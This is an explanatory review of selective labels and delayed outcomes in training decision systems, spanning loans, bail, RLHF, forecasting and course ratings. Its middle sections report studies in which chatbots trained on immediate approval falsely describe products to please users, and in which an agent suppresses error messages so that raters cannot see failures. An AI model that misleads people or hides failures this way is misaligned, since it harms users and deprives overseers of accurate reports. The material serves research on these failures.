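# Delayed outcomes and selective labels in training institutional decision systems

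## What an institution learns from its own decisions, and when

A lender learns whether an applicant will repay only if it approves the loan, and even then it can take years, because a five-year loan can go bad in its fifth year. Courts, hospitals, schools and employers are in much the same position. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail until trial cannot find out whether that person would have come back to court, and an employer has no performance reviews for the people it turned down.

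Institutions now train software on records of their past decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes automated decision systems as tools that use statistical patterns in past cases to make predictions about new ones, usually for a judge, doctor or caseworker to act on. Over 60% of the US population lives in places where courts use such tools in pretrial decisions. The training data have two gaps. First, they contain outcomes only for the options that earlier decision makers chose, a condition known as selective labels (a "label" is the outcome that a model learns to predict). Second, outcomes such as repayment, survival and graduation become known only months or years after the decision.

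Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, gave the first gap its name. Their leading case was bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant, and released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants. A model's accuracy on the released therefore need not match its accuracy on everyone, which makes it hard to say whether the model beats the judge. (Their own way round this exploits differences between decision makers.)

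Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, trace the selective labels problem, which is older than its name, to econometric work by Heckman in 1979 and Manski in 1989 on samples with missing outcomes. Judges and loan officers are a peculiar case because the person whose decision leaves an outcome unrecorded is trying to predict that same outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) raises this point as an objection to the usual statistical corrections. A competent loan officer refuses the people most likely to default, so the missing cases are likely to differ from the recorded ones in their risk of default.

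### A thousand loan applications

Some notation helps. Let X stand for the recorded features of an applicant, such as income and credit history. Let D be the decision, 1 if the lender approves and 0 if it refuses. Let Y* be the potential outcome of approval, meaning what would happen if the lender made the loan, whether or not it does: 1 for a default, 0 for repayment. The recorded outcome is then

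Y = D × Y*.

Y equals Y* for an approved applicant and 0 for a refused one, whatever the value of Y*. A zero can therefore mean "repaid" or "refused", and Y can be interpreted only together with D. A developer who drops D and trains on Y alone is labeling every refused applicant as having repaid. A hospital makes the same mistake if it counts untested patients as healthy.

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants and records one feature for each, the applicant's group. Group A might be people with long credit histories and group B people with short ones.

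| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Defaults among approved | 27 | 33 | 60 |
| Default rate among approved | 6% | 22% | 10% |
| Refused | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| Defaults if the lender had approved the refused | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The lender's recorded default rate of 10% covers only the 600 loans it made, so it doesn't measure the risk of lending to all 1,000 applicants. Group A supplies half of the applicants but three quarters of the loans, so the average gives more weight to the safer group. The 22% default rate among group B's borrowers also may not hold for the 350 people in that group whom the lender refused.

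The past policy, also called the "logging" or "behaviour" policy, is the rule or human practice that produced these decisions. A candidate policy, or "target" policy, is a new rule or model whose results the lender wants to know before using it. The propensity is the probability that the past policy chose a given option for a case with given recorded features. Here the propensity of approval is 450/500, or 0.9, in group A and 150/500, or 0.3, in group B.

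If the candidate policy would approve more of group B, the lender has at least some evidence, because it approved some of that group before. This condition is called overlap. It holds when, for every kind of case, the past policy sometimes chose every option that the candidate policy would choose. It fails whenever a fixed rule decided a type of case in advance. If the lender never lent to anyone with a recent bankruptcy, its records contain no such loans, and collecting more records under the same rule will not add any. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* gives a parallel example from criminal justice, where the law makes some offenders ineligible for bail.

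Overlap is not enough if past decisions also depended on information missing from the records. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls consulting for a company that wanted to automate very small loans. Its human loan officers could react to "intangibles" that nobody entered in the database. If such an impression is also related to repayment, it is a hidden confounder, meaning something that the past decision maker saw or reacted to, that affects the outcome and that is missing from the records. In symbols, P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 1) then differs from P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 0).

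In the example, the officers may have interviewed everyone in group B and approved the 150 who seemed most reliable. If they were good judges of reliability, more than 22% of the other 350 would have defaulted. If they were responding to accent or dress, the 350 may have been no riskier than the people they approved, and the table would be the same in either case.

Missing outcomes also hide wrongful refusals more than bad loans. D'Amour could easily check the cases in which the model was stricter than the loan officers, because the officers had made those loans and there were repayment records to compare with the model's predictions. Where the model was more lenient, there was no loan and so no repayment record. In the example, the lender sees the 60 defaults and pays for them, but it can't identify any good borrowers among the 400 applicants it refused, and those mistakes mainly hurt the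 applicants. A manager who reviews only the recorded mistakes will therefore find reasons to tighten the lending rule but none to loosen it.

A fairness audit can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a regulator asks whether the lender approves the same share of good borrowers, meaning people who would repay, in both groups. In data on approved loans the answer is always yes, because the 423 good borrowers in group A and the 117 in group B are all people the lender approved. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that this measure always shows a gap of zero when an auditor computes it on accepted people only. The real gap might be very large. If half of the refused applicants in each group would have repaid, the lender approved 94% of the good borrowers in group A and 40% in group B.

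### What exactly is missing

The word "missing" covers several different situations, and they matter later because they call for different evidence.

Sometimes an outcome exists but goes unobserved, as when a patient has cancer and no doctor tests for it. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, studied 54,746 younger women in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. About 51% had a mammogram in the ten years after enrolment, and 3% of those women received a breast cancer diagnosis. The doctors may have known things that the database lacks, such as how much pain a patient was in or how sick she looked, so the records alone cannot rule out that all of the untested women had the disease, or that none did. Outside information can help because the disease exists whether or not anyone tests for it. The study took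 a prevalence of 2% for the whole population from published statistics, which implies a rate of roughly 1% among the untested.

Loans are different because there is no outcome unless the lender approves the application. A refused applicant may borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may record how that went, but that is a different loan, perhaps at a different interest rate. Valdrighi and colleagues distinguish labels that exist for everyone but are hidden from labels that exist only after acceptance, and their mathematics covers both. In practice, the difference determines whether the institution can find a missing outcome later. It can still test the patient, at least for a while, but it cannot check the outcome of a loan it never made.

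Bail decisions resemble loan decisions, since a detained defendant has no chance to miss a court date, just as a rejected applicant has no chance to default. As *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out, one can compare a prediction about a detained defendant only with the human decision. This is a poor test, because a model that copied every mistake the judges made would pass it.

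In the last situation each option has an outcome of its own. A hospital that chooses between two treatments, a and b, faces two potential outcomes for each patient, Y*(a) and Y*(b), and observes one of them. Here refusal is no longer the issue: every patient may have a complete record, and half of the comparison is still absent for every patient. The lending example avoids this complication because the lender treats the result of a refusal as known: no loan, so no default. (For the applicant, of course, a refusal has consequences too, and a lender that cared about them would be back in the hospital's position.)

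*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) is about patients whose doctors are trying to predict their neurological recovery. Treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery is observed. The study scores the model in the ordinary way when the outcome is certain, and otherwise asks experts for a clinically informed guess about what would have happened.

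### Waiting for the outcome

Delay would be a problem even for a lender that approved everyone. If loans run for five years, a model trained in 2026 has complete outcomes only for loans made by 2021. Applicants and the economy have changed since then.

The developer can wait for complete outcomes and train on old loans, or use recent loans and count everyone who has not yet defaulted as a good borrower. Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026), in *Drift or Immaturity?*, tried both on 4.2 million American mortgages. For each of 13 year-ends between 2006 and 2018, they trained models on what a lender could have known at that date, then compared the predicted default rates for the six most recent years of loans with the actual rates.

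| Training data | Median error in predicted default rate, 2006–2012 | The same, 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcomes, which no lender had at the time | 3% | 3% |
| Defaults so far, all other loans counted as good | 66% | 59% |
| Only loans old enough to have complete outcomes | 78% | 116% |

Counting unfinished loans as good made the predicted default rates far too low. Waiting for complete outcomes did worse, with an error of 116%. That must be an overestimate, since an underestimate cannot exceed 100%, and it arose because the loans with complete outcomes after 2012 included those that the 2008 housing crisis had hit. Default rates changed tenfold in that period, so this is a harsh test, and old data would presumably cause smaller errors in a calmer market.

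The ranking of borrowers suffered less. A common measure of ranking is the chance that the model gives a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random non-defaulter. Using defaults so far instead of final outcomes lowered this chance from 0.85 to 0.81 in the earlier period and from 0.79 to 0.74 in the later one. A lender that only needs to sort applicants by risk loses less than one that uses the predicted default rate to set interest rates or reserves.

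A partial correction is to divide the default rate on file by the group's maturity, m, which is the share of its eventual defaults that have already happened. The rate on file is m times the final rate, so the division recovers the final rate. If a quarter of the invented lender's 60 defaults have occurred, its file shows 15 defaults on 600 loans, or 2.5%, and 2.5% divided by 0.25 is 10%. Yin and colleagues found that training on labels corrected in a similar way cut the mortgage error by more than half after 2012, but by only 18–42% in the crisis years. In their preregistered replication, it cut the error by 73% on small-business loans and by 91% on federal civil cases. The comparison was with no correction at all, which is a weak baseline.

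Because m is estimated from older loans, it can be wrong for new loans, which may go bad at a different speed. In one worked example, a lender has watched a group of loans for two years, and they default 30% faster than earlier loans. Their true seven-year default rate is 10% lower than that of the earlier loans, but the standard correction gives an estimate that is 7% higher.

A low count of recent defaults can mean that borrowers have become safer or that they have not had time to default, and a larger sample does not show which is true. Yin and colleagues tested a method that chooses its training period by discarding older data once they look different from new data. When outcomes were incomplete, the method discarded older loans because they had had more time to default, and its error on the mortgages rose to 90% as the sample grew.

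### Why the two gaps make each other worse

If the invented lender's file includes both refusals and delayed outcomes, column Y has 15 ones and 985 zeros once a quarter of the defaults have been recorded. Of the zeros, 400 belong to refused applicants, 45 to borrowers who will default later, and 540 to borrowers who will repay. Column D identifies the refused applicants, but nothing in the file yet distinguishes the future defaulters from the borrowers who will repay.

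*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) draws on an earlier survey that classifies data streams by whether labels arrive immediately or late, and for all cases or only some. The survey found that the combination of late and partial labels was the least explored of the four. Lenders usually face this combination. Prati and de Faria use the model's predicted probabilities in place of each pending outcome until the real one arrives. The bias of this interim estimate depends on how accurate those probabilities are, which can only be checked against outcomes. On real data, the correction helped with some measures in some settings and was only partial for others.

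Neither of the obvious remedies solves both problems, either. Waiting completes the records of approved loans but adds nothing about refused applicants. The lender could instead explore, approving a few applicants whom its current rule would turn down to learn how they do. But the full outcome of such a loan made in 2026 isn't known until 2031, so the lender makes five more years of decisions under a rule it could not check.

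The age of the data also affects the selection. The loans with complete outcomes are those that the lender approved under its 2021 policy. If it has since become stricter with group B, the propensities of 0.9 and 0.3 and the unrecorded impressions of the interviewers at the time belong to a rule it no longer uses. Correcting for the selection requires reconstructing how the institution made decisions five years ago, often from only the decisions themselves.

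### Ratings on the same day

When outcomes take years to arrive, a developer may instead ask people whether the system's advice looks right. This immediate preference feedback consists of ratings or comparisons that people give before anyone knows the consequences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a central method for training chat assistants, relies on it. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) credits the approach to Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained Atari-playing and robotic agents from human comparisons.

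Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers that people have written. They then show raters two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a second model, the reward model, that gives each answer a score r. Under the standard assumption, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

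σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. In the last stage, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. They include the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and training too hard for a high score can lead the language model to exploit the flaws. The score r measures what raters prefer, so it reflects later outcomes only as far as the raters foresaw them.

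For many chat questions this is good enough. In an example the survey takes from a public data set, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer names Jacob Zuma and the other Cyril Ramaphosa, and the rater prefers the second. The rater sees both answers and can check them in a minute.

An institution cannot compare the results of approving and refusing the same loan, because it can carry out only one of those decisions. If it approves the loan, the result will take up to five years, and if it refuses, there will be no repayment record at all. It can ask an officer to compare a memo recommending the loan with one advising against it, but the officer's answer will be an opinion about which memo argues better. In RLHF, by contrast, a developer can get a rating for any answer the model can write, including answers that no user ever sees.

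The consequences also tend to fall on someone other than the rater. Liu, Raji and colleagues note that the users of institutional systems are the decision makers, while the people they decide about "can only respond, appeal, or contest". A loan officer's approval of advice is evidence about what suits the loan officer. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that a system that does exactly what the organisation operating it intends can still lead to bad outcomes if that organisation's goals conflict with other people's. They add that democratic feedback and regulation might correct this, but take years or decades.

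Chat differs from institutional decisions in degree. A user who asks a chatbot whether to refinance a mortgage and then refinances will also learn the result long after any rater has chosen between the chatbot's two candidate answers.

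## Experiments that train models on immediate approval

A loan officer who rates a memo before the loan has run its course has to forecast the result, partly from the memo itself. An optimistic memo can raise the forecast without making the borrower more likely to repay. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes immediate preference feedback more harmful than random noise would. Random mistakes by raters would mostly cancel out over thousands of ratings. But when the advice itself makes raters overestimate the result, training rewards the advice that misleads them most, so the model learns to sound optimistic. The paper calls this a Goodhart's law dynamic, in which a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it.

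The researchers tested the argument on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses because they could observe both the approval and the result in these tasks.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

In their model, a user talks to an AI system and then acts, and the benefit comes from the action. Let s be the actual state of the world, such as which televisions in a shop have 8K resolution. Let z be the user's state of mind when the conversation ends, which determines what the user does next. The user's expected utility is then EU(s, z). Nobody rating the conversation knows s for certain, so a rating has to average over somebody's beliefs about s.

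The foresight value uses the user's own beliefs, b:

foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z).

The hindsight value uses the beliefs of a simulator, P, which does not have the conversation among its inputs:

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s).

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a customer that the cheapest television has 8K resolution, and the customer buys it. The foresight value is high because the customer believes the claim. The hindsight value is low because the simulator uses the product data, so the simulated outcome reflects the television's actual resolution. Someone who rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation supplies the foresight value. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the rater sees a simulated outcome before giving a rating.

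The simulated future must also be long enough to include the late outcome. Liang and colleagues prove that a rater who sees N steps of consequences misses at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference in value, where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With yearly steps and γ = 0.9, the most a rater can miss is 90% in ordinary RLHF (N = 0), 53% after five years and 11% after twenty.

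### Training a shopping assistant

In each of the three settings, a user chooses among three options or takes none. Every option has a price and eight features, and the chatbot's data list each feature as present, absent or unspecified. The user has one firm requirement and must ask the chatbot which options meet it. In some versions, the user can't see the prices either.

Taking nothing gives a true utility of 0, and an option that fails the requirement gives −1. Otherwise, it is the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price the user paid. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Option A had 8K and cost $1,860. Option C also had it and cost $1,438, so C would score 1 and A would score 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. Option B cost $1,010, but its resolution was unspecified. A model trained on immediate feedback recommended B as the cheapest 8K set,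 and the customer bought it. A model trained with hindsight recommended C.

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers in training in place of humans and also simulated the outcomes. For each comparison, it consulted the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and chose the shop whose service it preferred. Under immediate feedback, it chose the shop right after deciding what to buy. Under "partial hindsight", it was first told whether its purchase met the requirement.

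Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task and used them to train two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. One training method, PPO, uses a reward model as the previous section described. The other, DPO, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly towards the preferred answers. The results for Llama-2-7B on the shopping task were as follows, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

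| Method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and average true utility fell below 0, the score for a customer who ignored the chatbot and bought nothing. On average, then, the advice did harm. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course settings.

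Training on immediate feedback may also make a model worse at other tasks. On a standard test, Llama-3-8B correctly judged whether answers to factual questions were made up 57% of the time. This fell to 50% after training on immediate feedback about shopping, and was 58% after training with hindsight.

### Two hundred people and ten scenarios

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people in the US to use two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. They drew ten shopping scenarios from their test set and assigned 20 people to each, ten per model. Participants received a requirement, asked about features or prices, read replies that the model had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally,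 buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it, and the regret rate measures how often they chose to return it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that compared the two models on immediate ratings would have found that the worse model scored 0.05 points higher, a tiny difference next to a standard deviation of about 1. Among users of the model trained on immediate feedback, the first rating had no significant correlation with true utility.

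This is good evidence that the two ratings can differ, but the setting was narrow. The products were imaginary and nobody spent any money. Half of the participants finished within five minutes, so the ratings "after the outcome" came only a few minutes later. Two hundred people read replies about only ten sets of products. The models were small and date from 2023 and 2024, and it's unclear from the study whether a stronger model would mislead people more or less.

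The study's participants tested the models but didn't train them. Liang and colleagues checked their simulated rater separately by having 30 people compare two shops in each of ten other scenarios. The simulated rater agreed with the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and agreement with the majority treats a 16 to 14 vote the same as a unanimous one.

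In one failure that is especially relevant to institutions, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The model trained with partial hindsight mentioned only A, which the customer bought and found suitable. Partial hindsight gives no information about products the customer didn't buy, so nothing in the feedback penalised the model for leaving out B. The selective labels problem therefore remains in a method meant to repair feedback. The paper also tests "oracle" hindsight, which reveals everything, but an institution can't get that from its records.

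### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator can in principle supply the missing outcome for any option, including the loan the bank refused. But it will be right only if somebody already knows how refused applicants would have behaved, which the bank does not. Liang and colleagues reply that their simulator may contain errors, but those errors do not depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them.

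Suppose the simulator values option a at V(a) + e(a), where V is the true value and e is the error. The reply is correct that advice can't change e(a), but it leaves out that advice can change which option the user takes. Training will therefore favour options for which the error happens to be positive.

The invented lender from the previous section shows how this could happen. If a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $3,000, lending is profitable as long as fewer than 25% of borrowers default. A simulator built from group B's approved loans predicts a default rate of 22% for the 350 people in that group whom the lender refused, which implies an average profit of $120 per loan. If the officers were good judges and the true rate is 35%, each loan loses $400 on average. A rater who sees the simulated repayments will prefer the memo that recommends lending. The lender will then lose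 $140,000 where the simulator predicted a gain of $42,000, even though no memo influenced the simulator.

Researchers in other areas have encountered the same problem. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats errors in a simulator and errors in a reward model as one mathematical problem, in which a policy trained on a flawed model finds the biggest exploit in that model. In robotics, *HaWMPO* (2026) warns that a robot trained in a learned simulator may learn actions that succeed only because of the simulator's biases.

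The simulated customer is another weak point because it reads the chatbot's answers. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents learned by serving a user played by a language model. When that user's replies had little random variation, the agents kept scoring well in training while their real competence at the tasks declined. They had learned phrasings that drew favourable replies from that particular simulator. Agents trained with a more varied simulated user held up better when a different model played the user.

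Liang and colleagues also tried a weaker simulator. They replaced the 70-billion-parameter model with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter one, and under PPO the true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. This supports their reply for shopping. But the simulator there was used to infer whether a product had a certain feature, and the experimenters had written the product descriptions. Lenders have no comparable list of refused applicants who would have repaid.

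### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even a rater who waits for the outcome may not see all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem without the delay. The rater judges finished work but has not seen all of it. In the main example, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads the log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, which makes the log of a failed installation look the same as if the agent had never tried. A rater who rarely suspects this will prefer that log to one that shows an error, so training will favour hiding errors.

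The mathematics uses two quantities. G is the true value of what the agent did, and G_obs is the value that the rater expects after seeing the visible part. Training on ratings maximises the average of G_obs. The rater overestimates when G_obs is above G and underestimates when it is below. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to some reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the agent looks better to the rater, and the rater's average overestimate grows.
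- Overjustification: the rater's average underestimate shrinks, but the true value falls as well. An agent might fill the log with details that the rater would rather not read, just to prove that it did the work.

Lang and colleagues compare a policy that is optimal according to the ratings but not in reality with one that is optimal in reality but not according to the ratings. They prove that the first policy must show at least one of the two behaviours, provided that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. In a bank, the two behaviours might be leaving a weak point in the application out of a memo and writing a memo so thorough that it delays the loan.

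One remedy is to work out what raters believe about the part they can't see and correct for those beliefs. In four small simulated tests, this produced the best policy three times, while ordinary RLHF never did, though the researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck. The remedy cannot work in general, because if two outcomes look identical to the rater, even unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs reveal only an average of the outcomes' values. For example, refusing a good borrower and refusing a bad one leave the same record, so ratings based on the record cannot reward a system for telling the two apart.

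### Ratings that change by themselves

People also change their answers when they have learned nothing new. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

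People departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison, and were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs. Models predicting the choices of the least consistent people had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher than models predicting those of the most consistent. Predictions for the inconsistent group also tended to get worse as the number of comparisons since training grew.

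The patients were imaginary, so no outcome could have prompted these changes. Some participants may have thought harder about the problem, and others may have been tired. A developer would want to follow the changes that came from more thought and ignore those that came from fatigue, but the choices alone don't show which are which. The participants were laypeople, and transplant doctors might be more consistent. But people might change their minds more over years than over days.

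For hindsight feedback, this means a lower rating after the outcome isn't necessarily a response to the outcome. A comparison group helps show whether it is. In the shopping study, the hindsight-trained model's average ratings hardly changed between the first rating and the second, so asking twice does not in itself lower a rating. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight chatbot users reported less trust when they re-rated 71 conversations about 44 hours later, but the study had no comparison group.

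Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, think the problem extends beyond single conversations. They use "alignment myopia" to mean training models on what users prefer now while neglecting the longer-term consequences. They review research on how repeated AI use affects people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of agency. One study they cite followed cancer specialists for a year and found that AI made them more productive at first, but their expertise gradually eroded.

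If that is right, judging individual answers in hindsight isn't enough. Every answer the specialists received could have been correct, in which case a rater who checked the results one at a time would have found nothing to object to. Denton and colleagues review other people's findings and report no experiment of their own, and they say immediate feedback is only one of several causes. It is still unknown how much of the harm a different training signal would prevent.

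### Waiting for the real answer

Some developers train models on what actually happened instead of using raters or simulators. Forecasting questions suit this well because the outcome, though delayed, becomes known whatever the model predicted, so the labels aren't selective. If a model gives a 60% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by March, everyone will know in March whether it did.

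Once trainers know an event's outcome, they can also score every forecast that the model could have made about it. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a language model makes four separate forecasts of each event, and all four are scored against the outcome. A bank that refuses a loan can't score two opposing memos about it in this way.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. For each question they picked a random date before it closed and gave the model news headlines from before that date. If the model's forecast was p and the outcome was y (1 for yes, 0 for no), the reward was

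−(p − y)².

The squared error is called the Brier score, and lower is better. Exaggerating a forecast makes its expected score worse. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a forecast of 1.

The model saw each question once, in date order, because repeated passes would have taught it the answers. In another run, the researchers added 100,000 machine-generated questions and combined seven forecasts for each test question. On 1,265 later questions, the average Brier score was 0.190, down from 0.215 before training. OpenAI's o1, a leading model not long before, scored 0.202, and the market's prices scored 0.151.

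Training on real outcomes still produced many extreme forecasts when the reward was badly designed. GRPO, a common training algorithm, divides each reward by the spread of rewards for the same question, which shrinks the penalty for rare but large mistakes. When a model was trained this way without further safeguards, 39% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Removing the division reduced the share of forecasts in those ranges to 8%, although some answers then contained gibberish.

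Delay also caused a problem like the one with unfinished mortgages. A question such as "Will this happen before June?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so a collection of recently resolved questions contains too many yeses. Turtel and colleagues restricted their test to questions whose scheduled closing date had already passed.

Other papers have since used this approach. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generates training questions from daily news, and *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a training set of 52,183 questions in that style, with evidence dated more than 30 days before each question resolved. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses live events. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) also trains its model to search for evidence. Training improved the model's calibration by 30–40%, where calibration is the match between its stated probabilities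 and how often events happened. Its Brier score of 0.254 was nearly the same as the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, which is much more expensive to run. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) found that existing models predicted gains in 69–76% of cases, although only 51% of the stocks rose. After training on actual returns, a 30-billion-parameter model forecast better than every leading model in the comparison.

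Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* that outcomes are slow and noisy, even where they are available. They checked 150 attempts at 30 live questions and found that attempts with faulty reasoning reached the right answer about as often as the others. They therefore had an AI judge score each stage of the model's research before the answer was known. The judge follows a fixed rubric, with criteria such as whether the sources are reliable and whether evidence supports each change in the forecast. A serious fault such as a made-up fact scores −1.

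After PPO training on these scores, the model's Brier score on 229 questions improved from 0.192 to 0.151. On a separate set of 126 Polymarket questions, it improved from 0.162 to 0.147, while the market scored 0.134. GRPO produced smaller gains. When the judge gave one score for a whole attempt instead of one per stage, PPO barely improved the result on the first set, scoring 0.197 compared with 0.198 for the untrained model. The comparisons do not include a model trained on outcomes, so they don't show that the rubric is the better signal.

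They do show that immediate feedback can improve late outcomes. The shopping experiments rewarded satisfaction with an answer, whereas this judge examined how the model had reached one. Chai and colleagues also prove that training on rubric scores has the same effect on average as training on the final result, with less noise, as long as the rubric is calibrated, meaning that each score equals the expected final reward at that stage. The rubric is then a surrogate, a short-term measure used in place of a late outcome, and checking its calibration requires real outcomes.

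## Human judgements in institutions compared with later results

Schools, hospitals and employers collected immediate judgements long before anyone trained a model on them. Students rate their teachers, patients rate their doctors and managers pick recruits. In a few cases, researchers have compared these judgements with what happened months or years later.

A judgement only needs to correlate with the late outcome to help predict it. Training a system to get more favourable judgements is riskier, because what pleases the judge may not improve the outcome. Most field studies can test the correlation, but few provide much evidence about causes.

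### Course ratings and later courses

At most universities students choose their professors, so a professor whose students go on to do well may simply attract better students. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) avoids this problem by studying the US Air Force Academy, where the registrar assigns students at random to sections of the required courses. The data cover 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. Every section of introductory calculus had the same syllabus and exams. The professors also divided up the marking by question, so a lenient marker could not favour his or her own class.

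Students then had to take the later courses that build on calculus, including several in engineering, even if they had done badly in the first course. The late outcome is therefore known for every student who did not drop out, which is rare in institutional records.

Carrell and West estimated how much each calculus professor raised students' scores in calculus and in the later courses. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised scores by about 5% of a standard deviation on either measure. Random assignment makes these estimates causal. Carrell and West then compared the estimates with students' ratings of the professors. The table shows how much a professor's estimated effect differed, in standard deviations, for each extra point of average rating.

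| What students rated | Professor's effect on calculus scores | Professor's effect on later scores |
|---|---|---|
| How much they learned | +0.59 | −0.47 |
| The instructor's effectiveness in helping them learn | +0.54 | −0.45 |
| Clear, well-organised instruction | +0.51 | −0.46 |
| The course as a whole | +0.49 | −0.39 |

Students gave higher ratings for "amount you learned" to professors whose students did worse afterwards. The professor whose students had the worst later results ranked sixth in student ratings and seventh in students' calculus results.

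The link between ratings and later results is a correlation, since nobody randomised the ratings, and it rests on a fairly small group of calculus professors. It is also less certain than the table suggests. When Carrell and West directly estimated how a professor's effect on calculus scores carried over into later courses, they got −0.14, a loss of 0.14 points later for each point gained in calculus, but they could not distinguish this from zero. The evidence that ratings failed to identify the professors who helped most in the long run is therefore stronger than the evidence that they pointed to the wrong ones. In an earlier version that covered more subjects, Carrell and West called the ratings only "poor predictors" of later results.

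The reasons are uncertain. Professors saw the exam in advance and may have taught to it. Students of professors with more than three years' experience did worse in calculus but better in later courses, perhaps because these professors covered more than the exam required. Or perhaps students who got a disappointing grade worked harder the following year, and poor teachers got credit for that effort. Whatever the reason, the calculus exam predicted results in later courses no better than the ratings did, so the subjectivity of ratings can't be the whole problem.

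### Satisfied patients

Evidence from medicine is more dramatic but much weaker. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults who had seen a doctor in the previous year. Respondents answered four questions about how well their doctors listened and explained things, and rated their care from 0 to 10. The study tracked deaths among 36,428 of them, and 1,396 died over an average follow-up of 3.9 years.

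The most satisfied quarter of patients had a 26% higher death rate than the least satisfied quarter (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). They also spent 8.8% more on health care in the following year and had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission. These figures are adjusted for age, income, insurance, smoking, several measures of health and previous use of care.

One explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and drugs, some of which do harm. Another is that very ill people rely more on their doctors and rate them more highly. Fenton and colleagues tried to rule out the second explanation by dropping patients who had both poor self-rated health and at least three chronic diseases, and the gap grew to 44%. But they counted only eight chronic diseases, which did not include cancer.

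Slides from UCLA list further objections. Only 21% of the deaths had causes that health care could have prevented, and more than half of the deaths occurred more than two years after the satisfaction survey. More than half of the patients who reported the best experiences reported worse ones a year later. Satisfaction in a single year is unlikely to have caused deaths so much later. Some other studies have also found lower inpatient mortality among more satisfied patients.

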